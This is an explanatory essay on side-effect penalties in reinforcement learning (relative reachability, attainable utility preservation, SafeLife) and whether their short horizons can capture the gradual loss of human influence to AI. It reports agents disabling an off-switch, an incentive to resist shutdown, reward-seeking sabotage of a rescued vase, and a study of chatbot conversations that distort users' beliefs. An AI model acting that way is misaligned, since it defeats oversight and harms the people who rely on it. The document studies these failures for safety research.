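# Short-horizon side-effect penalties and the slow loss of human influence to AI

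## Impact penalties, episodes and the gradual loss of influence

An impact penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward when the agent changes its surroundings more than its task requires. It is meant to prevent damage that nobody thought to forbid. For example, a robot told to cross a room should not knock over a vase on the way, even if its instructions never mention vases. Researchers have worked on these penalties, also called side-effect penalties or impact regularizers, since the mid-2010s, and did much of the early testing in very small simulated worlds.

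Some researchers fear that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI systems take over more of the work and more of the decisions, without any single AI task explaining the loss. Whether a penalty on each task could help prevent this depends largely on how far ahead the penalty counts side effects and how far ahead anyone can predict them.

### Agents, rewards and episodes

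Impact penalties are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. Its standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. For example, a robot might have to carry a box across a living room, with a vase standing on the straight line to the far door. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot and the vase are and whether the vase is whole. An action is something the robot can do next, such as stepping left or standing still. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. If the robot walks into the vase, for instance, the next state will almost certainly contain a broken vase. The reward is a number that the designer assigns to what happens, and the policy is the rule by which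 the robot picks an action in each state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the robot got there.

Designers often divide the agent's activity into episodes. An episode is a run from a starting state to a stopping point, over which the reward adds up. The world then resets, so the vase is whole again and the robot is back at its starting place, whatever happened in the previous run.

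Within an episode, later rewards usually count for less. The designer chooses a discount factor, written γ, between 0 and 1, and the agent's objective becomes the reward now, plus γ times the reward one step later, plus γ² times the reward after that, and so on. With γ = 0.99, a reward ten steps away keeps about 90% of its weight, one a hundred steps away keeps 37%, and one five hundred steps away keeps less than 1%. The weights sum to 1/(1−γ), and that number of steps is a rule of thumb for the effective horizon, the distance beyond which effects count for little. It is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. Because the weights shrink gradually, over a third of the total weight lies beyond the effective horizon, but only about 5% lies beyond three times that distance.

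A step has no fixed length in clock time. If the robot acts once a minute, γ = 0.99 gives an effective horizon of an hour and forty minutes, and the weight on an event one year away has more than 2,000 zeros after the decimal point. Extending the effective horizon to ten years at the same pace would require a γ of about 0.9999998. The designer could instead keep γ at 0.99 and make each step last five weeks, but that is too long for a robot that has to walk around a vase. A designer can also drop discounting (γ = 1) so that every step counts equally, but in an episodic task the sum still stops at the end of the episode.

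### The penalty, part by part

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split what a designer wants into two rewards, one for the task and one for how the agent treats everything else. The first is comparatively easy to write down, since the designer built the agent for that task. The second would have to cover everything that could go wrong. An impact penalty is a crude stand-in for the second, and the case for it is that people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so a large change is more likely to be unwelcome than welcome. The general form is

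$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_t, b_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step t and $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward the designer wrote down. The baseline $b_t$ is the state used for comparison, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and λ sets the weight of that deviation relative to the task reward.

To see what λ does, suppose the robot earns 50 for reaching the door and loses 1 for every step, with six steps on the straight path and eight on the detour. Without a penalty, the straight path earns 44 and the detour 42, so the robot takes the straight path and breaks the vase. If a broken vase counts as a deviation of 1, penalized once, the detour earns more for any λ above 2. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares the vase with an omelette, which nobody can make without breaking eggs.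 If the omelette earns 50 and the broken eggs also count as 1, the agent still makes it as long as λ is below 50. The formula has no term for whether damage is intended. It treats the eggs differently from the vase only because more reward depends on breaking them, and only when λ is between 2 and 50.

To find a setting in that range, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that did best on a score that was hidden from the agent and measured what the designer actually wanted. This works when the result is clear by the end of an episode, but there is no such score to tune against for a harm that only appears after years.

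A deviation measure that simply gives 1 whenever the agent can no longer restore the baseline penalizes breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred, so after the first, the agent can break the rest without further penalty. Later measures avoid this by comparing the agent's position with the baseline across many states it could reach, or many goals it could pursue, and averaging the results. Both kinds measure the agent's options, so they reflect people's options only to the extent that the two happen to coincide.

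To compare baselines, suppose the vase is on a conveyor belt from which it will fall and break, and the agent's job is to take it off. One candidate baseline is the starting state. With this baseline, the agent is penalized for every change, including changes that other people cause. In a companion experiment with a sushi belt, combining it with either of the two more refined deviation measures led the agent to remove a dish before a hungry customer could eat it. Another candidate is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing all episode. The vase would be broken in that world, so rescuing it counts as a deviation. In several of the experiments, the agent collected its reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt.

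The stepwise inaction baseline removes this incentive. It is the state that would have followed had the agent skipped only its latest action, so the agent receives a penalty for each change once, when it makes the change, and undoing the change later does not cancel the penalty. Lindner and colleagues point out that this is sometimes the wrong result. A robot that opens the front door on its way to the shops ought to close it before the wind blows over a vase in the hall. If the penalty takes account of delayed effects, the robot already received the penalty for the vase when it opened the door, and closing the door does not reduce it.

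### Rollouts and world models

The stepwise baseline alone does not account for delayed effects. Suppose the agent places a vase on the belt. One step later the vase is still whole, so the actual state barely differs from the baseline. Two steps later it falls and breaks, but it was already on the belt before the agent's latest action. The vase would have broken even if the agent had skipped that action, so the breakage adds no penalty.

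Krakovna and colleagues close this gap with inaction rollouts. A rollout is a simulated sequence of future states, and in an inaction rollout the agent does nothing from a given state onward. They run one from the actual state and another from the baseline state. The vase breaks in the first and survives in the second, and the agent is penalized for the difference as soon as it sets the vase down. The rollouts must be long enough to reach the step where the vase breaks, because if they stopped a step earlier, the vase would be intact in both. Comparing the two futures at a single later moment misses whatever happens after that moment, so Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every future step and discount later differences at the same geometric rate as delayed rewards. When the discount factor γ is low, lengthening the rollout therefore changes the penalty little.

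The rollouts in these experiments also relied on a perfect model of the environment, which was available because the environment was a small grid that the researchers had programmed themselves. Outside such a grid, an agent would usually need a world model, which is a learned model that predicts what happens next given the current state and an action. It can predict several steps ahead by using each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction, but any error in one step then carries into the next.

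Even perfect prediction would not solve every problem with impact penalties. Lindner and colleagues observe that many real environments are chaotic, meaning that a tiny disturbance leads to a very different future. Almost any action then produces a large deviation from doing nothing. The agent stays still if λ is high, and if λ is low enough to let it act, the penalty no longer separates serious damage from the ordinary effects of any action. Lindner and colleagues expect the difficulty to grow for agents that predict in finer detail, because they detect more of these effects.

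### A loss without a breaking point

Human influence means people's ability, alone or through institutions, to affect the outcomes that matter to them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well in large part because they cannot run without human labour and thought. As AI systems become more competitive substitutes, that dependence weakens. People then have less influence through deliberate acts such as voting and buying, and institutions face less of the unplanned pressure to keep people well. A loss of influence in one area aggravates losses in others, as when companies that have replaced their workers spend the proceeds on shaping policy and public opinion. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that people could end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" without any AI system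 seizing power.

Each link in that chain is an ordinary activity. A firm hands its purchasing decisions to software, a student decides against a profession that machines may soon take over, and a government collects more of its revenue from AI companies and less from taxes on wages. In each case an AI agent may have done its job and broken nothing. Kulveit and colleagues note that societies have changed radically "in a matter of years" before, and these processes are also best measured in years, since hiring, training and tax revenue rarely change faster.

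### Steps, hours and years

The experiments with impact penalties are tiny by comparison. In the conveyor-belt experiment, an episode lasts 20 steps. Krakovna and colleagues trained each agent for 10,000 episodes, or up to 200,000 steps, but the belt and the vase returned to their starting positions for each episode. An experiment with 10,000 small changes to a world that never reset would be much closer to the situation that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

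AI agents now do much longer tasks than moving a vase. The usual measure comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a chart regularly updated by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

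METR has since extended the measurements in a November 2026 post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, as of October, agents working unaided completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. These are the company's own estimates about its own staff and products.

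None of these numbers is an episode length. METR states that its time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can act by itself; agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The numbers also don't measure how far into the future an agent's effects extend. For example, an agent might spend ten minutes writing a hiring policy that a company follows for ten years.

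METR's counting rules also show why longer tasks would not, by themselves, help a penalty capture the slow loss of influence. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because nothing ties the problems together. That makes sense for measuring ability, but human influence could erode almost entirely through work of this sort, done by many agents for many employers, with each piece finished in an hour and the effects adding up outside any single task. A penalty that covered the whole of every task, however long, would still start from zero on the next one.

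One question is whether a short-horizon penalty is too small, or zero, for small shifts in influence, because the comparison stops after a few dozen or a few hundred steps and starts again with each episode. The other is whether anyone could compute a penalty over years, since the estimate would have to come from a model of a whole society and its errors would emerge slowly. Slow feedback is already a handicap elsewhere in AI. According to Newsroom America's account of the METR update, reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm. The same difficulty applies to a forecast of who will hold influence in ten years, which takes ten years to check.

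## How far ahead existing side-effect penalties look

An impact penalty can miss a late harm because the episode ends before the harm arrives, the discount factor gives distant harm almost no weight, or the simulated rollout stops too early. These are separate settings, and the most restrictive one determines how far ahead the penalty reaches. With a discount factor of 0.97, for example, a rollout of 1,000 steps is hardly better than one of 200, because an event 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

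In a 2021 survey, Lindner and colleagues listed three main measures of how far an agent has moved the world from its baseline: relative reachability, attainable utility preservation (AUP) and the future-task reward. Their inventors published them between 2018 and 2020 and tested them mostly in small gridworlds. All three measure what the agent could still do from its current state, but they differ in what they compare and when.

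### What each penalty compares

Relative reachability comes from the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues. It starts from how easily the agent can get from a state x to a state y:

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the journey takes under policy π, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor used only for reachability. With $\gamma_r$ = 0.99, a state five steps away has a reachability of about 0.95. A state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with the baseline state $s'_t$:

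$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\left(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\, 0\right)$$

If half of all possible states contain an intact vase, breaking the vase makes half of the states unreachable, and the penalty is at most one half. Because the formula takes the maximum with 0, the agent is penalized for closing off states but gets no credit for opening up new ones. In one test, the agent has to push a box out of its way, either into a corner, where it stays permanently, or sideways, where the agent can still move it. Neither push lets the agent restore the exact starting position, and agents penalized only for making the baseline state unreachable chose the corner. Relative reachability penalizes the corner push more because it makes more states unreachable.

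The penalty compares the current state with the current baseline at every step. It looks ahead only through $\gamma_r$, inside R. Krakovna and colleagues also tried $\gamma_r$ = 1, which turns R into the probability of ever reaching the state. That removes the horizon but makes the speed of recovery irrelevant, since a state that takes ten million steps to reach counts as fully available. A loss of influence that people could reverse only after a century would add nothing to the penalty.

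Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, $R_1$, $R_2$ and so on, which can be random. For each of them the agent learns a Q-function, $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$, which is the best discounted total the agent could collect for that goal if it took action a in state s and then pursued the goal as well as possible. This is the goal's attainable utility. The penalty adds up how much an action changes it:

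$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing for one step, so this is a stepwise inaction baseline. The agent then maximizes

$$R - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{Penalty}}{\text{Scale}}$$

where R is the task reward and Scale is the sum of the values $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$ over all the auxiliary goals.

Dividing by Scale expresses the penalty as a fraction of what the agent could attain after doing nothing for one step, so the units of the auxiliary rewards cancel. Taking the absolute value penalizes gains as much as losses. Turner and colleagues chose the absolute value because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

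The auxiliary goals do not have to resemble what the designer cares about. In a test similar to the one with the box, using five random reward functions as the auxiliary goals was enough to keep the agent from wedging a crate in a corner. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal is correlated with the ability to achieve others.

The future-task reward approaches side effects from the other end. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, argue that side effects matter because somebody may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. They therefore give the agent a bonus for leaving the world in a condition where it could carry out other tasks:

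$$r_{aux}(s_T) = \beta\, D(s_T) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s_T), \qquad V_i^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps needed to finish it from state s, and β sets the weight of the bonus. The factor D equals 1 if the current task has just ended and 1−γ otherwise, because γ can be read as the probability that the current task continues for another step. At γ = 0.99, each step has a 1% chance of being the last, after which the future task begins.

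The next task starts from the state the current task ended in, so an agent that broke the vase loses the bonus for any next task that needs the vase whole. Of these measures, only the future-task reward explicitly includes something after the current task in its definition. But it includes only one future task, and a goal that takes N steps to reach counts for only $\gamma^N$.

On its own, the bonus leads the agent to take sushi from a hungry customer, as the starting-state baseline did, because the food is useful for many possible tasks. Krakovna and colleagues remove this incentive by imagining a second agent that did nothing during the current task. A future task then counts as finished only when both agents have finished it, so the exponent of γ becomes the larger of $N_i(s_T)$ and $N_i(s'_T)$, where $s'_T$ is the state the idle agent has reached.

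If the diner would have eaten the dish anyway, the idle agent can never complete a task that needs the dish, so the bonus for that task is 0 whatever the real agent does. In deterministic environments, the corrected bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability. In tests, an agent with the basic bonus took the dish in every episode, while an agent with the corrected bonus never did. The protection became weaker when Krakovna and colleagues estimated the bonus with a small neural network. On a three-box puzzle too large for the exact method, the agent caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without a bonus.

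### What a delay does to the penalty

The stepwise baseline needs inaction rollouts to catch delayed effects, such as a vase breaking a few steps after the agent puts it on a conveyor belt.

Suppose the vase will fall k steps after the agent puts it down, and the agent could pick it up again at any time before then. Let V be 1 as long as the vase can be saved and 0 once it has broken. Without rollouts, V is the same in the actual and baseline states at every step, so the total penalty is 0.

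In the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues replace V with its discounted average over the rollout:

$$RV(s_t) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} \gamma^j\, V\!\left(s_{t+j}^{(t)}\right)$$

The superscript (t) marks states reached by doing nothing from step t onward, and the factor 1−γ makes the weights add up to 1. If the vase is on the belt, V is 1 for the first k steps and 0 after that, so the average is $1-\gamma^k$. If the vase is still in the agent's hands, the average is 1. The agent therefore receives a penalty of $\gamma^k$ when it puts the vase down. If the simulation stops after H steps, the penalty falls to $\gamma^k - \gamma^H$ when k is less than H, and to 0 otherwise.

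With γ = 0.99, the penalty for breaking the same vase is 0.98 if it falls after two steps, 0.37 if it falls after 100 steps, and less than 0.01 if it falls after 500 steps. Cutting the simulation off at 100 steps lowers the first penalty to 0.61 and the other two to 0.

AUP has a further difficulty with delay, which Turner and colleagues illustrate with an off-switch. The agent will shut down unless it disables the switch within its first two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, with a reward of 1 for every step. If the agent disables the switch at once, it can collect 1 + γ + γ² and so on, which adds up to 1/(1−γ), or 250 at γ = 0.996. If it idles for one step, it can still disable the switch on the second. Turner and colleagues put the value of idling at γ/(1−γ), or 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is the difference, which is 1. Compared with actually being shut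 down, which is worth 0, the penalty would have been 250. (On a strict count, waiting for one step costs the agent nothing, since it stays on throughout, and the penalty would be 0. The shortfall is about 250 either way.)

The gap arises because a Q-function measures how well the agent would do if it pursued the auxiliary goal as well as possible from the next step onward. Anything the agent could still do or undo one step later therefore hardly changes the value today. Likewise, if an action starts a process that will take away people's options in ten years, but the agent could halt it tomorrow, attainable utility stays almost the same today and on each following day until the process becomes difficult to halt.

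Rollouts fix the off-switch case. The agent simulates disabling the switch and then idling, and compares that with idling throughout, rather than comparing one action with one idle step. After two steps the agent is on in one future and off in the other, so the comparison captures the full difference of 250. In the experiments, AUP without rollouts disabled the switch unless λ was above 1, a setting at which an agent never finishes a task that ends the episode. AUP with rollouts left the switch alone and also passed the other four tests.

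Turner and colleagues found that rollout length made no difference provided the rollout covered the relevant interaction. In a grid, the designer knows that the switch acts after two steps, but nobody has a comparable figure for how long a firm's decision to automate its purchasing takes to change who has influence over the firm.

Lengthening the rollouts causes another problem, because the agent does nothing in them after its first action. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps and then, in the rollout, can't prepare its landing. They suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead. Krakovna and colleagues described a related problem in 2018. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so spilling coffee in the car adds nothing to the damage already in the baseline. Idling is harmless over nine steps in a grid, but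 an agent that handles a company's purchasing and then idles for five years would leave the company without supplies in both simulated futures. It would then be hard to isolate the effect of one purchasing decision on anyone's influence.

### The open door

Even a rollout that is long enough and perfectly accurate can leave the agent without a reason to prevent a delayed effect. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, a robot opens the front door on its way to the shops, and a vase will break if the door stays open. With the stepwise baseline (the paper's "stepwise mode"), the robot is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. Once it is outside, doing nothing would also leave the door open and the vase broken, so walking on adds no penalty. Closing the door would take an extra step and earn no reward, so the robot leaves it open.

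The result would be worse under AUP, because it penalizes changes in both directions. Saving the vase departs from what would happen by default, so AUP would penalize the robot a second time for closing the door.

Krakovna and colleagues recommend running the baseline from the start of the episode instead, which they call initial mode. The penalty then always compares the outcome with a world in which the robot stayed at home and the vase is intact. Leaving the door open leads to a deviation from that world and closing it does not, so the robot closes the door.

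But initial mode brings back the incentive to return a rescued vase to the conveyor belt. Krakovna and colleagues propose giving the agent task reward for every step on which the vase is intact, rather than once for the rescue. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to stop the agent from putting the vase back may also be large enough to make it ignore other damage. They add that many tasks have no clear finished state, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward after the job is done has a reason to resist being switched off. They consider the problem unsolved, and the 2020 proposal does not answer the last of these objections.

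Initial mode also requires much more prediction. The stepwise baseline branches off from the current state of the world, so it can use whatever has already happened. Initial mode requires a continuous account of what would have happened without the agent since the episode began, which means five years of alternative history for an agent that has worked in a ministry for five years.

Chance events make this harder. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and it should avoid breaking the vase itself in the other nine. So it has to compare the actual world with one in which the same accidents happened. A programmer can arrange this in a simulation by reusing the same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do it outside a simulation.

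### Longer episodes in SafeLife

The longest episodes in this line of work, at up to 1,000 steps, come from SafeLife, a test environment that Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, built on Conway's Game of Life. In that game, each cell of a grid lives or dies at every step depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. A SafeLife agent moves through the grid to build patterns in marked places or remove red ones. Green patterns, which are often fragile, have no effect on its reward. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells have moved from where they would have been without the agent.

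In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP to four SafeLife tasks. They used a single auxiliary reward, which a neural network derived from the agent's random exploration. The table below compares the time-related choices.

| Penalty | Baseline | Episode | Discount factor (effective horizon) | Treatment of delayed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
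| Relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues, 2018 | Several, including stepwise | 20 steps in the conveyor-belt test | 0.99 for reachability (100 steps), or 1 | Discounted rollout over all future steps, with a perfect simulator |
| AUP in gridworlds, Turner and colleagues, 2019 | Stepwise | At most 20 steps | 0.996 (250 steps) | Rollout to step 9, with a perfect model |
| Future-task reward, Krakovna and colleagues, 2020 | Initial | Until the task ends or a step limit | 0.99 (100 steps); 0.95 (20 steps) with a neural network | Baseline from the start of the episode, plus one future task |
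| Simple penalty in SafeLife, Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019 | Starting state | At most 1,000 steps | 0.97 (33 steps) | None |
| AUP in SafeLife, Turner and colleagues, 2020 | Stepwise | About 780 steps on average in one task | 0.97 (33 steps) | One-step comparison, no rollout |

The discount factor's effective horizon is longer than the episode in the small grids but shorter than the episode in SafeLife. At the first step of a 780-step SafeLife episode, the last step has a weight of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹.

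Wainwright and Eckersley chose the discount factor of 0.97 because of how SafeLife gives rewards, and side effects had little to do with the choice. An agent earns points for completing a pattern and loses them if the pattern falls apart. With a long horizon, the expected gains and losses tend to cancel, so the agent learns slowly. With a much shorter horizon, it protects the points it has and gets stuck. A value of 0.97 avoided both problems, and Turner and colleagues kept it for the side-effect penalty too.

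AUP nevertheless caused fewer side effects by the end of these long episodes than an agent trained by the same learning algorithm without a penalty. It caused 27.8% as many on the easiest building task, 39% as many on a building task with sources of random new growth, and 63% as many on one with more green cells to disturb. On the removal task, it prevented only about a quarter of the side effects. Task performance suffered little in most cases. AUP earned 11% more reward than the unpenalized agent on the task with random growth, but less on the more crowded building task.

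For comparison, Wainwright and Eckersley tried a simpler penalty for every cell that differs from its starting state. On the static building task, a moderate penalty lowered the side-effect score from 0.35 to 0.21 and lengthened the average episode from 499 to 773 steps. On a removal task with randomly growing yellow patterns, the same penalty raised the disturbance to those patterns from 0.09 to 0.87, because agents destroyed new growth to return the grid to its starting state.

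The AUP results are the best evidence that a penalty looking 33 steps ahead can prevent harm that is visible hundreds of steps later. This works when there is an early sign of the harm. In a static level, an agent that walks into a green pattern changes it within a step or two, and the penalty only has to detect that first change.

SafeLife also has navigation levels, where the agent has to reach an exit through green patterns that oscillate and never recover from a disturbance, or through yellow ones that soon grow back. Both kinds of disturbance look much the same for the first few steps. An agent without a penalty reached the exit in 64% of the levels and scored 0.62 for damage to green cells. With the mildest version of the simple penalty, it reached the exit in only 6.7% of the levels and scored 0.65, so the penalty made the agent fail most levels without reducing the damage. Turner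 and colleagues left the navigation levels to future work, so their AUP results don't cover the test most relevant to a slow loss of influence.

SafeLife's scoring covers a longer horizon than any of the penalties. To compare the world with and without the agent, Wainwright and Eckersley run both versions for another 1,000 steps after the episode ends and average the results. They can do this because they have the simulator and because patterns in SafeLife settle down or start repeating in far fewer than 1,000 steps. They use full simulation only for scoring, not training, but suggest that agents could learn an approximate simulator. Errors in the learned simulator would limit how far ahead an agent could usefully predict.

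### A loss that begins after five years

In principle, AUP can still account for options that disappear long after the task is done. Its definition does not mention episodes, and a Q-function adds up reward for as long as the world continues. If one of the auxiliary goals were for a person to be able to overrule the purchasing software, an action that would remove this ability in five years would lower the goal's attainable utility today.

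The gridworld experiments of Turner and colleagues did not use this. The episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, and every auxiliary value drops to 0 because the agent can no longer pursue anything. The penalty for finishing therefore equals Scale, and the agent's net reward for finishing is 1−λ, or 0.33 at their default setting of λ = 0.67. The reward is the same whether the agent leaves a vase intact or about to fall. Damage during the episode is still penalized when it happens, but an accident due one step after the finish adds nothing to the penalty. The future-task reward avoids this problem because its world continues into the next task.

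Suppose, then, that the world never resets. An agent makes one decision a day, the auxiliary goal is worth 1 for each day on which people can overrule it, and γ is 0.996, the value that worked best in the crate test. The whole future is worth 250. One of the agent's decisions will permanently end people's ability to overrule it, starting in five years, or 1,825 days. Assume also that nobody could reverse the decision once the agent has made it, so that the one-step comparison misses nothing. The loss then has a weight of

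$$0.996^{1825} \approx 0.0007$$

and it lowers the attainable utility from 250 by about 0.17. Making it impossible to overrule the agent for today only, with everything back to normal tomorrow, would lower it by 1. The penalty would thus treat one lost day now as about six times worse than a permanent loss that begins in five years.

For the permanent loss to keep half its weight, γ would have to be about 0.9996, an effective horizon of nearly seven years. The formula allows this. A designer could also keep γ at 0.996 and use steps of a year, which would give the loss a weight of 0.98, but the agent would then need a way to measure its impact in yearly aggregates.

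The obstacle to a higher discount factor (γ) is that the auxiliary values become harder to learn. Turner and colleagues varied γ and found that a low γ made the agent reluctant to move at all, because each step changed its immediate surroundings and these dominated the auxiliary values. Above 0.996, performance fell as γ approached 1, because the agent needed more samples to learn what its auxiliary goals were worth. Krakovna and colleagues could set γ to 1 for relative reachability, but they left that setting out of their attainable utility tests because the values did not converge.

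These difficulties appeared in grids with a few dozen states, where agents can gather experience very easily. Turner and colleagues trained each agent for 6,000 episodes of at most 20 steps, or up to 120,000 steps. At one step a day, 120,000 steps would take about 330 years.

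## How human influence could erode over years, and the evidence

Even an agent with centuries of experience to learn from would need to know what makes people lose influence, how fast it happens and what might stop it. Kulveit and colleagues describe the causes in detail but don't estimate how fast the loss happens. The main measurement since then covers conversations with one company's chatbot, and the rates in a model that does give dates come from doubtful sources.

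### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues think people owe more of their influence to being needed by firms and governments than to votes, strikes or boycotts. Nobody has seen a society that could do without people, so it is hard to judge how much being needed matters.

People are both the economy's workers and its customers. About 60% of US GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Most consumers can pay because they earn wages. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to more complex ones. If AI can do the complex tasks too, wages shrink, and what households want has less effect on what firms produce.

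Firms might make this switch even if nobody wants the outcome. A firm that has people check every decision will be slower than a competitor that doesn't. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Minimum wages and social security contributions apply to people but not to software. If students avoid a profession because they expect machines to take it over, employers have more reason to automate it.

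The early stages might look like success, because people could live on investments or state payments and grow richer even as their share of economic decisions falls. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. In one of the paper's illustrations, inspired by Korinek and Suh's economic simulations, wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before machines have taken over the last tasks, so a forecast that extended the early trend would get the direction wrong.

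In this account, culture is a competition among ideas, habits and beliefs, which survive if people pass them on. Some harmful ones spread widely, but one that ruined its community usually disappeared with it. This limit weakens if AI systems also produce, select and pass on culture. An early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their exchanges with it, newspapers reported on them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. The harm was small, and the case shows only that a cultural pattern can spread partly through machines.

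Governments need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that lives on AI revenue with rentier states, which live largely on oil or similar income and depend less on their citizens. The comparison doesn't extend to staffing, because an oil state still needs people to run its police and ministries, whereas AI could replace many of them too.

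### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the channels through which a healthy sector could correct a failing one also carry harmful influence. States regulate markets and public opinion restrains states, but the tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its economic power to shape both policy and public attitudes.

A remedy in one sector can also create a weakness in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Households have money to spend again, but they now depend on the government's payments, and the government no longer depends on their taxes. If the government also restricts manipulative AI content, it gains power over what people read. Giving voters more direct control would counter that, but it would also let a culture that AI systems have helped shape influence policy more directly. An impact penalty that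 tracked only household income would count the payments as a gain and would not measure the shift in power.

Kulveit and colleagues give no timetable for the loss of human influence. The only dates in their paper come from a 2024 essay by Andrew Critch, who saw a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. Critch placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050. Kulveit and colleagues quote this estimate without adopting it. They also leave open at what point human influence would become critically weak, and how to tell AI that strengthens people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. Their argument would be much the same whether the loss took ten years or sixty, but a side-effect penalty would need a much longer horizon if it took sixty.

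### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Sharma and colleagues looked for what they call situational disempowerment, in which someone's beliefs become less accurate, or their judgments or actions depart from the values they actually hold. A transcript rarely shows what those values are, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit their job. Claude might mislead them about their suitability for other roles, or lead them to care more about titles than about creative work. It might also write a cover letter that leaves out their real motivations, which they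 then send unchanged.

A small model first removed conversations in which the issue hardly arises, such as purely technical work. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| Type of potential | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion (Claude confirms or invents false beliefs) | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
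| Value judgment distortion (the user lets Claude decide what is right) | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion (the user hands over personal decisions) | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were more common, at roughly one conversation in 50 to 70 for each type. Rates also varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one type, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

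Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. They found signs of actual harm less often. Users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. Both numbers are probably too low, since someone who regrets sending a message may never return to say so.

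In over 95% of test cases, the model's rating was within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rating of moderate counts as agreement even when the human chose mild. Mild cases are two to four times as common as moderate ones, so rating even a modest share of them as moderate could change the moderate rates considerably.

### Why a rising share is hard to interpret

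Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over that year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual harm also increased over the summer, then declined at the end of the period.

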